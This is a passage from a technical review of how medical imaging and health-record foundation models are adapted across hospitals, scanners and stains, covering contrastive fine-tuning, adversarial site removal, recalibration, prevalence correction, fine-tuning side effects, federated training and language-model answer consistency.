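where $W$ stays fixed, $B$ has only 32 columns and $A$ only 32 rows (leaving out a constant scaling factor). If $W$ has 1,536 rows and columns, it contains 2.4 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ together contain about 98,000. After training, the developer adds $BA$ to $W$, so the adapted encoder runs as fast as the original.

The training images come from PLISM, the dataset that Schoenpflug and colleagues used for their simulations. Its slides hold small samples of 46 human tissue types. Laboratory staff cut neighbouring sections, stained them in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners, which gives 91 images of nearly the same tissue. Software aligned the images, so each of 16,278 tiles has a counterpart under all 91 combinations of stain and scanner.

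At each training step, SPECTRA picks two conditions, $a$ and $b$, and 900 locations. For the tile at location $i$ under condition $a$, the network has to find the matching tile among the 900 under condition $b$. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between tile $i$ under $a$ and tile $j$ under $b$, the loss for one tile is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{900} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.07.$$

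(The full version adds weights for tiles of similar tissue, which made little difference to robustness for most encoders.)

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the correct match. If the correct tile has a similarity of 0.8 and the other 899 have 0.5, the probability is 7% and the loss is 2.6. Lowering the others to 0.2 raises the probability to 85% and cuts the loss to 0.16. If all embeddings are identical, the probability is 1 in 900 and the loss is 6.8, so this loss also penalises collapse heavily.

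All 900 candidates share one scanner and one stain, which, as explained earlier, removes the reward for recognising either. The loss shows how. Suppose condition $b$ adds the same vector $\delta$ to every candidate $t_j$. The similarity with the query $q$, measured as a simple product, becomes

$$q \cdot (t_j + \delta) = q \cdot t_j + q \cdot \delta.$$

The last term is the same for all candidates, so it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor and cancels. The cancellation is only approximate with cosine similarity. If the candidates came from several conditions, $q \cdot \delta$ would differ between them and not cancel.

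Matched tiles under two stains come from neighbouring sections, so they don't contain exactly the same cells. Training the network to treat them as identical may teach it to ignore small but real differences in tissue, a risk the paper acknowledges.

### What SPECTRA improved and what it made worse

The group adapted seven pathology encoders, with three training runs each. The average robustness index rose for all seven, by 0.048 for Virchow2 and by 0.366 for Phikon-v2, the weakest at the start. The group used the same index to choose which version of each encoder to keep, so the gain on it is not independent evidence. All the chosen versions came from steps 100 to 200 of a planned 500. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.366, but other tests are needed to show whether the encoders became more useful.

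After adaptation, the hospital had much less influence on which tiles were close together. On the same benchmark, the balanced accuracy of a nearest-neighbour tissue classifier barely changed (−0.005 to +0.003). Results on other tasks were mixed.

| Test | Result after adaptation |
|---|---|
| Predicting gene activity from tissue (HEST, nine tasks) | Average correlation up by 0.002 to 0.017 for all seven encoders |
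| Mutations, grades and subtypes (CPTAC, 38 tasks) | Average AUC up by 0.009 to 0.038 for all seven |
| Classifying tiles with a linear head (THUNDER, 16 data sets) | Average macro-F1 up for six of seven, by up to 1.7 points |
| Calibration of those heads | Average ECE worse for four of seven |

Averages over many tasks can hide losses on a particular one. AUC for tumour grade in squamous lung cancer fell for all seven encoders, by 0.016 to 0.085. Using neighbouring sections as matches might suppress the fine detail that grading depends on, but the experiment did not test this.

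Predicting EGFR mutation, the task used to test ScanGen, is another exception. SPECTRA lowered AUC on it for six of the seven encoders, by 0.005 to 0.033. With H-Optimus-0, for example, SPECTRA lowered AUC from 0.797 to 0.782, whereas ScanGen, tested on different specimens, raised it from 0.821 to 0.835. ScanGen trains on the mutation labels while it aligns the scanners, which should help it keep the information this task requires.

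For Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h, calibration error increased by more than it varied between training runs. Their average ECE rose from 0.029–0.040 to 0.038–0.045. Most of the increase came from small breast data sets. On one of them, UNI2-h's ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.234, although that figure is imprecise because there were only 132 test images. A laboratory that switches to an adapted encoder needs to retrain its heads anyway, and it should recheck their probabilities and thresholds at the same time.

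The most consistent loss was on a THUNDER data set of TCGA tiles from 32 cancer types, where accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. Source site and cancer type are closely linked in TCGA, so a head that can no longer recognise the institution loses a shortcut to identifying the cancer type. The encoder may also have lost useful information about the tissue. Testing on institutions kept out of the head's training would help to separate the two explanations, because only lost tissue information should reduce accuracy there.

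### Ten encoders and an undisclosed method

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues had reported similar gains for ten encoders a few months earlier, in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026). The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On Patho-Bench, a set of slide-level tasks, the average score rose for all ten encoders, from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. The abstract gives a 43% improvement in performance, but that figure comes from the encoders' rankings and does not mean predictions became 43% more accurate.

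Five encoders appear in both studies. The ECE values come from the linear heads on THUNDER. The starting values differ between the studies because each group ran the benchmark itself.

| Encoder | Original index | Index, SPECTRA | Index, Filiot and colleagues | ECE, SPECTRA | ECE, Filiot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.038 → 0.039 | 0.045 → 0.030 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.029 → 0.038 | 0.024 → 0.023 |
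| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.039 → 0.045 | 0.037 → 0.025 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.040 → 0.035 | 0.036 → 0.032 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.040 → 0.045 | 0.036 → 0.042 |

The two methods reach nearly the same robustness index, but calibration worsened for four of these five encoders under SPECTRA and for only one in the July study. Across all ten encoders in the July study, calibration improved for five and worsened for five. Greater robustness therefore does not always worsen calibration, but nobody can yet say which difference in training prevented it from doing so.

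Filiot and colleagues have not published their method. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, as of September 2026 their paper did not give the loss, the training data, how they built the training pairs or which weights they trained. The group has released two of the ten adapted encoders, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k), but no training code. A hospital can test those two on its own slides, but it cannot apply the method to another encoder or check whether the training data overlap with its test set.

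The paper states that the five Camelyon hospitals took no part in the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, automatic grouping sorted Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon tiles by hospital, regardless of whether a tile showed cancer. Afterwards, it sorted them largely by whether they showed cancer. The original Phikon improved much less. Its index on Camelyon rose from 0.01 to 0.24, so among neighbours that matched a tile in either tissue or hospital but not both, most still matched in hospital.

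Filiot and colleagues also studied where in the network the change happens by passing SCORPION images through H-Optimus-0 and testing after each layer whether they could match scans of the same tissue. The adapted encoder reached the same matching accuracy as the original about eight layers earlier. They conclude that correcting only the final embedding can reduce the scanner's effect but not remove it. The layer results fit this conclusion, but the researchers did not compare their encoders with a corrected final embedding.

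### Making the site unpredictable

Another family of losses penalises the site signature directly. The developer adds a classifier that tries to predict the site from the embedding, and trains the model to make it fail:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\psi}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{site}}(\theta, \psi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights that produce the embedding and the diagnosis, and $\psi$ for those of the site classifier. A technique called gradient reversal trains both at once:

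1. The model turns a case into an embedding, from which the head predicts the diagnosis and the site classifier predicts the site.
2. The site classifier adjusts its own weights to reduce its error.
3. Before the site classifier's correction reaches the embedding model, the software reverses its sign, so the embedding changes in the direction that makes the site harder to predict.
4. After training, the developer discards the site classifier.

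If three hospitals contribute equally and the embedding contains no information about the site, the site classifier can only guess, with a loss of $\log 3$, or 1.10. A higher loss is not better, because a classifier that is confidently wrong still receives information about the site, which a newly trained classifier could learn to use. The developer should therefore test the finished embeddings with new probes, including nonlinear ones.

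This approach works with frozen pathology encoders. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, trains a small adapter on top of the encoder and reports that the hospital became much harder to predict while disease classification stayed the same or improved. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) tests the same arrangement on a collection balanced by disease and hospital. This balance avoids the errors that, by Zhao and Gordon's theorem, are unavoidable when disease prevalence differs between hospitals.

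A variant in *Harnessing Adversarial Distillation to Customise Debiased, Disease-Specific Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) first trains a separate network to recognise the site. A small breast cancer model then learns to imitate several pathology encoders, while gradient reversal discourages it from reproducing the site-recognition network's features.

Gradient reversal also works with health records, where the site signature comes from clinical practice. One hospital may order a blood test for every patient, while another orders it only for those who seem seriously ill. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, combine gradient reversal with a second penalty that addresses this kind of difference. For each hospital $e$, they find the linear head $w_e$ that predicts best from the embeddings, and penalise differences between these heads:

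$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{e,\,e'} \lVert w_e - w_{e'} \rVert^2$$

In the example, having had the blood test signals danger at the second hospital but not the first, so the best head for each hospital gives it a different weight. The penalty favors an encoder that drops such features and keeps those that mean the same at every site.

They trained on records from three hospital systems and tested on a fourth. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and sudden deterioration within 48 hours.

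| Training | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, new hospital | ECE, new hospital | Hospital predicted from embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on masked records, then fine-tuning | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 | 78.4% |
| Task loss only | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 | 72.1% |
| Task loss and both penalties | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 | 39.7% |

The penalties improved AUC at the new hospital by 0.023 over the task loss alone and by 0.030 over masked pretraining. They roughly halved the drop in AUC from the training hospitals to the new one. Each penalty also helped on its own. Gradient reversal reached an AUC of 0.834, and matching the heads reached 0.831.

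These results are promising but come from a single new hospital, without patient numbers or confidence intervals. The method also assumes that a hospital's practices affect the records but not the outcome. That is doubtful for readmission, which depends partly on how a hospital discharges its patients and follows them up. Zhang and Li say they aim to hide which hospital a patient came from among patients with the same outcome. But their site classifier receives only the embedding, so the penalty still conflicts with unequal prevalence, because it discourages the model from showing that one hospital has more deaths than another.

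### How many scanners are enough?

*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* provides the best evidence. The researchers trained ScanGen with two to six scanners, in different combinations, and always tested it on all six. Consistency improved with each added scanner up to five, then levelled off. With three scanners, it had already improved by 27%.

The choice of scanners also mattered. All the best combinations included the Leica Aperio GT450 and the Hamamatsu scanner. The worst most often included both Leica Aperio models, which produce similar images. A laboratory that can borrow only three scanners should therefore choose three different makes. It may not need many specimens, since ScanGen used 54 for its contrastive loss.

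The 27% is an average over all six test scanners, three of which had been used in training, so the benefit for a scanner outside the training set could be smaller. SPECTRA's test has a similar limitation because the two scanners kept out of training, a Leica Aperio GT450 and a Hamamatsu S210, came from manufacturers whose other models were used in training. On the conditions kept out of training, the adapted encoders found the matching tile on another scanner more than 99% of the time, compared with 75% to 98% before adaptation. The test used tissue locations that were also in the training data, so it measures how well the encoders handle new recording conditions but not new tissue.

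Invariance penalties also need data from several sites. With only one site, the site classifier has nothing to distinguish and there is only one best head, so both penalties disappear. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, recommend consistency between differently coloured versions of an image when the data come from a single laboratory. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, likewise train adapters with strongly altered images instead of paired scans. They found fewer signs of the source data set in the embeddings, but claim only that the features may be more robust.

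### Which methods have been tested at new hospitals?

| Study | New in the test | What the group measured there |
|---|---|---|
| *SCORPION* | Three scanners | Agreement between outlines |
| ScanGen | Patients, but no scanners | AUC and CoV for one mutation |
| SPECTRA | Two scanners and three stains | Matching of tiles |
| Filiot and colleagues | Five hospitals | Robustness index and grouping of embeddings |
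| Zhang and Li | One hospital | AUC and calibration |
| Hua and Zhou | Patients from other institutions, at another magnification | Detection of oral cancer |

Only the last two studies in the table tested predictions on patients from institutions not used in training, and their results conflict. Hua and Zhou combined the consistency loss with alignment of embeddings within each class. They first tested this on five simulated centres, made by recolouring images from one public collection. With embeddings from a frozen pathology foundation model, it raised AUC at centres left out of training from 0.923 to 0.934. But when they tested all their trained models on 150 patients from other institutions, no method did better than chance.

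They attribute the failure to the scale of the images, because the new images showed a different field of view. The models had learned in training to ignore colour, the only thing that differed between the simulated centres. Training on paired scans could fail in the same way, because it teaches a model to ignore differences between scanners, but not differences in tissue preparation or patients.

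No study in the table tests a model on both a new hospital and a new make of scanner and also reports how many patients' results change. A developer with scans from six devices could come close by leaving out one make at a time, training on the rest, and comparing each patient's result on the excluded scanner with their results on the others. If the specimens came from a hospital that supplied no training data, the comparison would also test the model at a new site.

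## Adapting a model to one site with local labels

Consistency training cannot teach a model which findings the doctors at a new hospital report, or how common each disease is there. That takes local data, usually with labels. The table orders the options by how much local data they need, though the amounts are rough and vary with the task.

| Option | What changes | Local data | Can the ranking of cases change? |
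|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | One cut-off | Labelled cases, with several dozen positives | No |
| Recalibration | One or two numbers that convert scores into probabilities | A similar number of labelled cases, or more | No |
| New head | Weights applied to a frozen embedding | Hundreds to thousands of labels | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the encoder's weights | Usually thousands of labels | Yes |
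| Continued pretraining | All of the encoder's weights | Very many unlabelled cases, plus labels for a new head | Yes |

The first two options are enough if the model already ranks local cases well, but neither can help if its local AUC is poor.

### Thresholds and recalibration

To set a threshold, a hospital runs the model on labelled local cases and picks the score that gives the sensitivity it needs. The number of positive cases limits how precisely the hospital can estimate that sensitivity. If a threshold catches 45 of 50 cancers, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. At 10% prevalence, the hospital has to label about 500 cases to find those 50 cancers.

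Recalibration changes the probabilities as well. Let $z$ be the model's logit. Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$, while temperature scaling fits a single number $T$:

$$p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az + b), \qquad p_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma(z/T)$$

Either way, the hospital chooses the values that make the local labels most probable. If the slope is positive, the cases stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

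Offsets and temperature scaling correct different faults. In the earlier example with eight slides, scanner B lowered every logit by 0.8, so an offset of 0.8 repairs the fault completely. Temperature scaling can't, because a logit of −0.5 stays negative when divided by any positive number. Temperature scaling suits a model that is too confident in both directions. If a model has both faults, an offset alone is not enough either. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports this for a classifier of small photographs, which was miscalibrated even without a change in class proportions.

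Evaluating an adapted model on the cases used to fit it makes the result look better than it is. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built models that predict antibiotic resistance at four American medical centres. They chose between calibration methods by the error on the test set and then reported that error. They also set one of their thresholds on the cases used to evaluate it. They acknowledge both problems and call for independent validation before clinical use. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) avoids both problems by splitting the labelled local patients into three groups, one to fit an offset, one to set thresholds and one to measure the results.

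### Correcting for prevalence

When only the prevalence differs, the hospital can calculate the offset instead of fitting it. With $\pi_{\text{train}}$ for the prevalence in the training data and $\pi_{\text{local}}$ for the local one,

$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = \operatorname{logit}(p) + \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{local}}) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{train}}).$$

A score of 0.70 from a model trained at 50% prevalence has log-odds of ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The log-odds of the prevalence are 0 at 50% and −2.20 at 10%, so at a clinic with 10% prevalence the score's log-odds fall by 2.20 to −1.35, which is a probability of 0.21.

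Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) needed this correction in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* because they had trained some heads on equal numbers of patients with and without each outcome. Without it, those heads would have greatly overestimated the probability of rare outcomes.

The formula assumes that the cases within each class look the same at both sites. This assumption fails for the two hospitals that Guo and colleagues studied. In-hospital death affected 0.6% of the children studied at one hospital and 3.6% of the adults studied at the other, which was American. An offset can account for the sixfold difference in risk, but not for the fact that children and adults die for different reasons.

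The correction also carries over any error in the original score, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the error keeps its size in log-odds. If the model gives 0.70 at 50% prevalence when the right score is 0.60, the corrected score at 10% prevalence will be 0.21 when it should be 0.14. Uncertainty about the local prevalence adds further error. A clinic that finds 10 cancers in 100 cases has a true prevalence of between about 5% and 18%, so the corrected value of a 0.70 score could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.33.

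The audit of conformal triage uses a version that doesn't rely on the training prevalence. It picks the offset $b$ that makes the average corrected probability equal the share of positives among labelled local patients. If the local scanner lowers every logit by 0.8 and correcting for prevalence requires a shift of −2.20, the fitted offset should be near −1.40, which corrects for both. Applying the prevalence formula on top of this offset would count the prevalence twice.

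Software can also estimate the local prevalence from unlabelled scores, but labels improve calibration more. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, resampled public text collections to change the class proportions and tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Correcting for the new proportions without labels lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points from 9.5 on financial sentiment, and by 1.8 points from 27.9 on hate speech. Recalibrating with labels lowered it much further. Most of the error existed before the proportions changed, so correcting for the change could not remove it.

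### GreenRFM at a hospital in China

Sometimes the model ranks local cases badly and needs more than an offset. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, adapted one model in increasingly thorough steps. The model, GreenRFM, learns from CT scans and their radiology reports. It can make a diagnosis without a trained head by checking whether a scan's embedding is closer to the embedding of a sentence such as "There is ascites" or to that of "There is no ascites".

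The researchers trained the model on part of a Stanford collection of 25,528 abdominal scans. They then adapted it to Anhui Provincial Hospital using 11,230 of the hospital's 14,038 scans and tested it on the other 2,808. A language model extracted labels for 30 findings from the hospital's reports, and the researchers averaged the AUC over those findings.

| Adaptation | AUC | Gain over no adaptation |
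|---|---|---|
| None, diagnosis by sentences | 0.705 | – |
| Rescaling of features inside the encoder | 0.714 | 0.009 |
| Local linear head on the frozen encoder | 0.768 | 0.063 |
| Rescaling and local head | 0.786 | 0.081 |
| New model trained only on local data | 0.804 | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole Stanford model | 0.821 | 0.116 |

A linear head on a frozen encoder closed just over half of the gap between no adaptation and full fine-tuning. A model trained on 11,230 local scans, without any Stanford scans, did better still. Pretraining at Stanford raised that model's score by only 0.018. Local training is practical here because GreenRFM trains in 24 hours on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and a lighter version trains in 4 hours on 6 GB.

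### Did the labels or the scanners cause the gap?

Li and colleagues conclude that local prevalence, diagnostic thresholds and label meanings explain more of the gap than scanners and protocols do. They base this on the small gain from the rescaling step, which adapts the encoder to new image characteristics, and the much larger gain from the local head, which can learn what the hospital means by each label.

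There is other evidence that labels differ between sites. Chinese radiologists reread 554 chest scans labeled "hiatal hernia" in CT-RATE, a public collection. By local practice, they would have reported the hernia in only 188 (34%). The difference is large, but it concerns one finding in another collection. Nobody had the original radiologists reread the same scans, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between readers.

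The adaptation results are weaker evidence than they look, and Li and colleagues say that the steps do not isolate single causes. A change in prevalence is the least likely explanation for these gains, because it leaves the AUC unchanged as long as the mix of cases within each class stays the same.

The rescaling step is also a poor measure of the scanner's effect. It changed only the scale and shift in the encoder's 20 normalisation layers, which may be too little to undo a difference in protocol. It also used label information, because the group trained it with local labels through a temporary head. The gain was 0.009 from rescaling alone and 0.018 when rescaling was added to the local head, so its apparent importance depends on the order of the steps.

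The local head introduced local labels and also replaced diagnosis by sentences with a trained classifier. A trained classifier has an advantage even without a change of hospital. On Stanford scans, GreenRFM's image encoder reached an AUC of 0.863 with a classifier, and the finished model reached 0.841 with sentences, although the encoder changes a little between those two stages. Perhaps a third of the 0.063 gain would therefore have appeared without any difference between the hospitals. Part of the remainder may still be due to the scanner, because a local head can also reduce the weight of features that the scanner distorts.

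A fairer comparison would be to train one linear head on Stanford labels and another on local labels, using the same frozen encoder, and test both on the local scans. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the images, radiologists from both hospitals would have to label the same sample of scans.

The result may not carry over to pathology, because CT scanners are calibrated to a common physical scale, on which water is always 0, and stained slides have no comparable scale.

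### When labels are scarce

Few hospitals have 11,230 labelled cases for a new task, and training on very few can give worse results than not training at all. *Beyond the Prompt* (Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) tested pneumonia detection on chest X-rays with a model that, like GreenRFM, compares images with sentences. When labels were scarce, combining several sentences and image embeddings raised the correlation between predictions and true labels by up to 43% for adults and 35% for children, compared with fine-tuning or a linear head. On familiar data, however, the same measure differed by up to 46% depending on how the sentence was worded, so a hospital using this method needs some labels to choose the wording.

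The number of labels needed for fine-tuning to beat a model used without them varies widely by task. Iqbal and colleagues compared Jev, which needs no labels, with DeBERTa, a smaller language model that they fine-tuned on each task. DeBERTa overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech and with 2,500 to 5,000 on sorting requests to a home assistant by purpose. On a third dataset, also of requests to be sorted by purpose, DeBERTa didn't clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set.

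In one of the most encouraging results, Guo and colleagues found that after continued pretraining, a health-records model with a linear head needed 128 labelled patients per task to match the average AUC of gradient boosting, a standard method for tabular data, trained on all local patients. But half of the 128 were meant to be positive cases, and at a death rate of 0.6%, finding 64 deaths takes about 11,000 admissions. The group also tuned the heads on full-size validation sets, so they used more than 128 labels per task. Getting these labels takes little work when the outcome is already in the record, but much more when a pathologist has to look at every slide.

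### How fine-tuning can harm other sites

Fine-tuning gave the best result at Anhui Provincial Hospital, but that figure doesn't measure how well the adapted model would perform back at Stanford. Adapting a model to one hospital can make it perform worse at another, as a small example shows.

Suppose an encoder detects a sign of disease through weight $a$ in images from the local hospital and through weight $b$ in images from another hospital. Pretraining has set both weights to 1. The head multiplies the result by $v$, whose correct value is 2. A new head starts with a small random $v$, say 0.05.

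If the developer trains everything at once on local images, $v$ and $a$ grow together until their product is 2. With small training steps, they stop at $v = 1.25$ and $a = 1.6$. No local image involves $b$, so it stays at 1. The model now scores local images correctly, but at the other hospital it multiplies the sign by 1.25 instead of 2.

Training the head first prevents this. With the encoder frozen, $v$ rises to 2. The local error is already zero when the developer unfreezes the encoder, so further training changes nothing and the model is right at both hospitals. In practice, some error remains and the encoder still changes, but less than it would with a random head.

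Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues described this mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Averaged over ten image collections, fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than training only a linear head on familiar data, but 7 points less accurate on shifted data. Training the head first and then fine-tuning improved accuracy on shifted data by 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

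In the same year, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed another remedy in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They averaged the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Compared with earlier methods, averaging raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and also raised it on ImageNet itself. The averaged model is no slower than the original. Both versions need a working head, and a hospital can get one by training the head first, so the two remedies are easy to combine. Choosing $\alpha$ well requires test cases from both the local site and other sites.

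Later work changed the fine-tuning itself. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2023), Goyal, Kumar and colleagues kept the original image-and-text training objective during fine-tuning and did slightly better on average than training the head first. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that low-rank adapters, the kind used in SPECTRA, preserved more of a language model's other abilities than full fine-tuning but learned less of the new task. These results come from photographs and text, so a hospital group that fine-tunes a shared medical model still has to retest it at every site that uses it. A hospital that keeps its own copy for its own patients can mostly ignore the problem until it buys a new scanner.

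### Continued pretraining and training across hospitals

Continued pretraining resumes the original training on local data, without task labels. Guo and colleagues (2024) were the first to test it across hospitals with a shared model of structured health records. The model had learned from the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next event, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result. The group tested the model on data from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and MIMIC-IV, a public collection from a Boston hospital, using eight tasks that included predicting death in hospital, readmission and abnormal laboratory results.

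| Model | AUC, SickKids | AUC, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Frozen Stanford model with a local head | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| The same after continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The frozen model's lead over gradient boosting could be due to chance, but after continued pretraining the lead was statistically significant at both hospitals. With 10% of the local records at SickKids and 40% in MIMIC-IV, the adapted model performed about as well as one trained from scratch on all of them, though each share still covered well over 100,000 patients. The shared model also processed fewer events than a local one, 51% fewer at SickKids, because its fixed vocabulary lacked many local codes.

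Guo and colleagues mention forgetting as a risk that researchers had barely explored in health records, but they did not retest the adapted models on Stanford patients.

A hospital with few records can instead train a model jointly with other hospitals. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* with 122,251 intensive-care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and MIMIC-IV. In federated training, each hospital trains its own copy of the model, a central server averages the weights and sends the average back, and the cycle repeats. Patient records never leave the hospital. Five to ten of these cycles gave almost all of the benefit.

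Hospitals with plenty of data gained little from training with other hospitals. With a longer training schedule, models trained and tested at the same hospital averaged an AUC of 0.810 over 12 outcomes, and pooling all the records in one place raised this to 0.816. On a shorter schedule, the better of two averaging methods changed the AUC by +0.001, −0.002 and −0.008 compared with local training.

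Hospitals with little data gained more, which fits the earlier finding that a shared model helps most when local labels are few. When local samples were smallest, a model trained only at the other two hospitals generally beat the local model. Local models caught up at around 3,000 training examples, though the number varied with the hospital and the measure.

Foundation models lost only 0.025 in AUC when transferred between hospitals, compared with 0.079 for gradient boosting. But Burkhart and colleagues appear to have trained the foundation models' heads on each test hospital's own labels, while the gradient boosting models were transferred without local training. If so, the foundation models had an unfair advantage, and a hospital without labels should expect to lose more than 0.025.

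### One patient with two correct risks

All of these methods improve a model for one site, but some make its outputs differ from those at other sites. The prevalence correction is the clearest example. A slide that scores 0.70 at the cancer centre, where prevalence is 50%, scores 0.21 at the screening clinic, where it is 10%. If the model is well calibrated, both scores are correct. But if both sites use a threshold of 0.5, a patient who moves between them gets a positive result at the cancer centre and a negative one at the clinic for the same tissue.

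Each number describes a population, so the correction should depend on why the patient was tested, not where the model runs. If the clinic's patient moves and the centre rescans her old slide, her risk is still 0.21, because the centre's 50% applies to people whose doctors referred them for suspected cancer. If a doctor later refers her because of a lump, that is new evidence and her risk rises.

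The sites can avoid most of the confusion by storing the score from before the correction alongside the corrected probability and the prevalence used.

| Output | Common or local | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score before prevalence correction | Common | Allows comparison between sites and over time, and a single rule for entry to a trial |
| Probability shown to the doctor | Local | Has to match the patients tested |
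| Threshold on that probability | Common if the consequences are the same | Depends on the harm of a missed case and of a false alarm |
| Reporting categories | Local where the rules differ | The same image should receive different labels |

Setting the threshold requires the most care. If a missed cancer does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, both hospitals should act on any probability above 0.10, and the slide is positive at both. A site may reasonably use a different threshold if, for example, it has too few specialists to follow up every positive result.

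Scanner corrections are also local, but they are meant to keep the common score the same. The agreement limits in the acceptance rule apply to that score.

If each hospital trains its own head or fine-tunes its own encoder, the hospitals no longer have a common score. At Anhui Provincial Hospital, the gain in AUC was too large to give up for consistency. A hospital group in that position can also run the original head, since most of the computation is in the encoder, which both heads can share if it stays frozen. The group can then use the local score to support diagnosis and the original score for trials and for patients who change hospital.

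## Language models served at several sites

A hospital group that runs one unmodified language model everywhere avoids the problem of separate local heads, but its sites can still get different answers for the same patient. The input can differ because hospitals have their own templates, date formats and abbreviations, and their staff phrase the same question differently. The servers can also differ in hardware, software, numerical precision and even model version. Sending identical text to every site detects only the differences caused by the servers.

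A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

### The same question in other words

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question from four public test sets, two on facts and two on mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the alternative wordings, and automatic checks discarded those that changed the meaning. The group used deterministic decoding so that random token selection would not explain differences between answers. The results for GPT-4.1 on the two factual sets follow.

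| Measure | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original wording | 76.3% | 38.3% |
| Correct on average over all wordings | 73.7% | 37.4% |
| Correct with at least one wording | 85.7% | 49.2% |
| Correct with every wording | 58.5% | 25.0% |
| Two random wordings get different labels | 10% | 14% |

Average accuracy hardly depends on the wording, but the share of questions the model answers correctly under every wording is much lower. Gains and losses on individual questions cancel out in the average, just as the AUC stayed the same when individual patients' results changed with the scanner. With Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, the original wording and a majority vote over all wordings gave exactly the same accuracy but different labels on 23% of the questions.

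The share correct with every wording can only fall as a tester adds wordings, so it is not a fixed property of the model. For two hospitals with one template each, the last row is more useful. It comes from

$$1 - \sum_l P_l^2,$$

where $P_l$ is the share of wordings that get label $l$ for a question. If eight of ten wordings get a correct answer and two an incorrect one, the result is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04, or 0.32.

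The labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so two different wrong answers count as agreement. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3 8B's answers under two wordings received different labels 17% of the time but were different numbers 29% of the time. A hospital should therefore compare the answers rather than their labels.

Some of the inconsistency comes from imperfect paraphrases. Human annotators confirmed that 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked had the same meaning. When the group also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original label differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For GPT-3.5, the share stayed at about 13%. The inconsistency is therefore real for weak models, but a substantial part of the small amount found in strong models may be measurement error.

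Faghih and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model writes its own paraphrases before answering. On SimpleQA this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but several of them also stopped giving "I don't know" as an answer. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct and from 39.5% to 68.2% incorrect. In a clinic, the increase in wrong answers would outweigh the gain in correct ones. A fixed template that every site fills in the same way removes the variation in wording without this side effect, though it does not show which wording gives the right answer.

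### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

All 13 of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on a simple bet. The model chooses between a guaranteed 5 to 15 points and a gamble with equal chances of 20 points or nothing. The guaranteed amount at which it switches away from the gamble shows its attitude to risk, and a model that only compares averages switches at about 10.

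The study distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is stability across repeated runs of one prompt, from parallel-forms reliability, which is stability across different versions of the prompt. Psychologists make the same distinction. All figures in the table are in points, and lower values mean greater stability.

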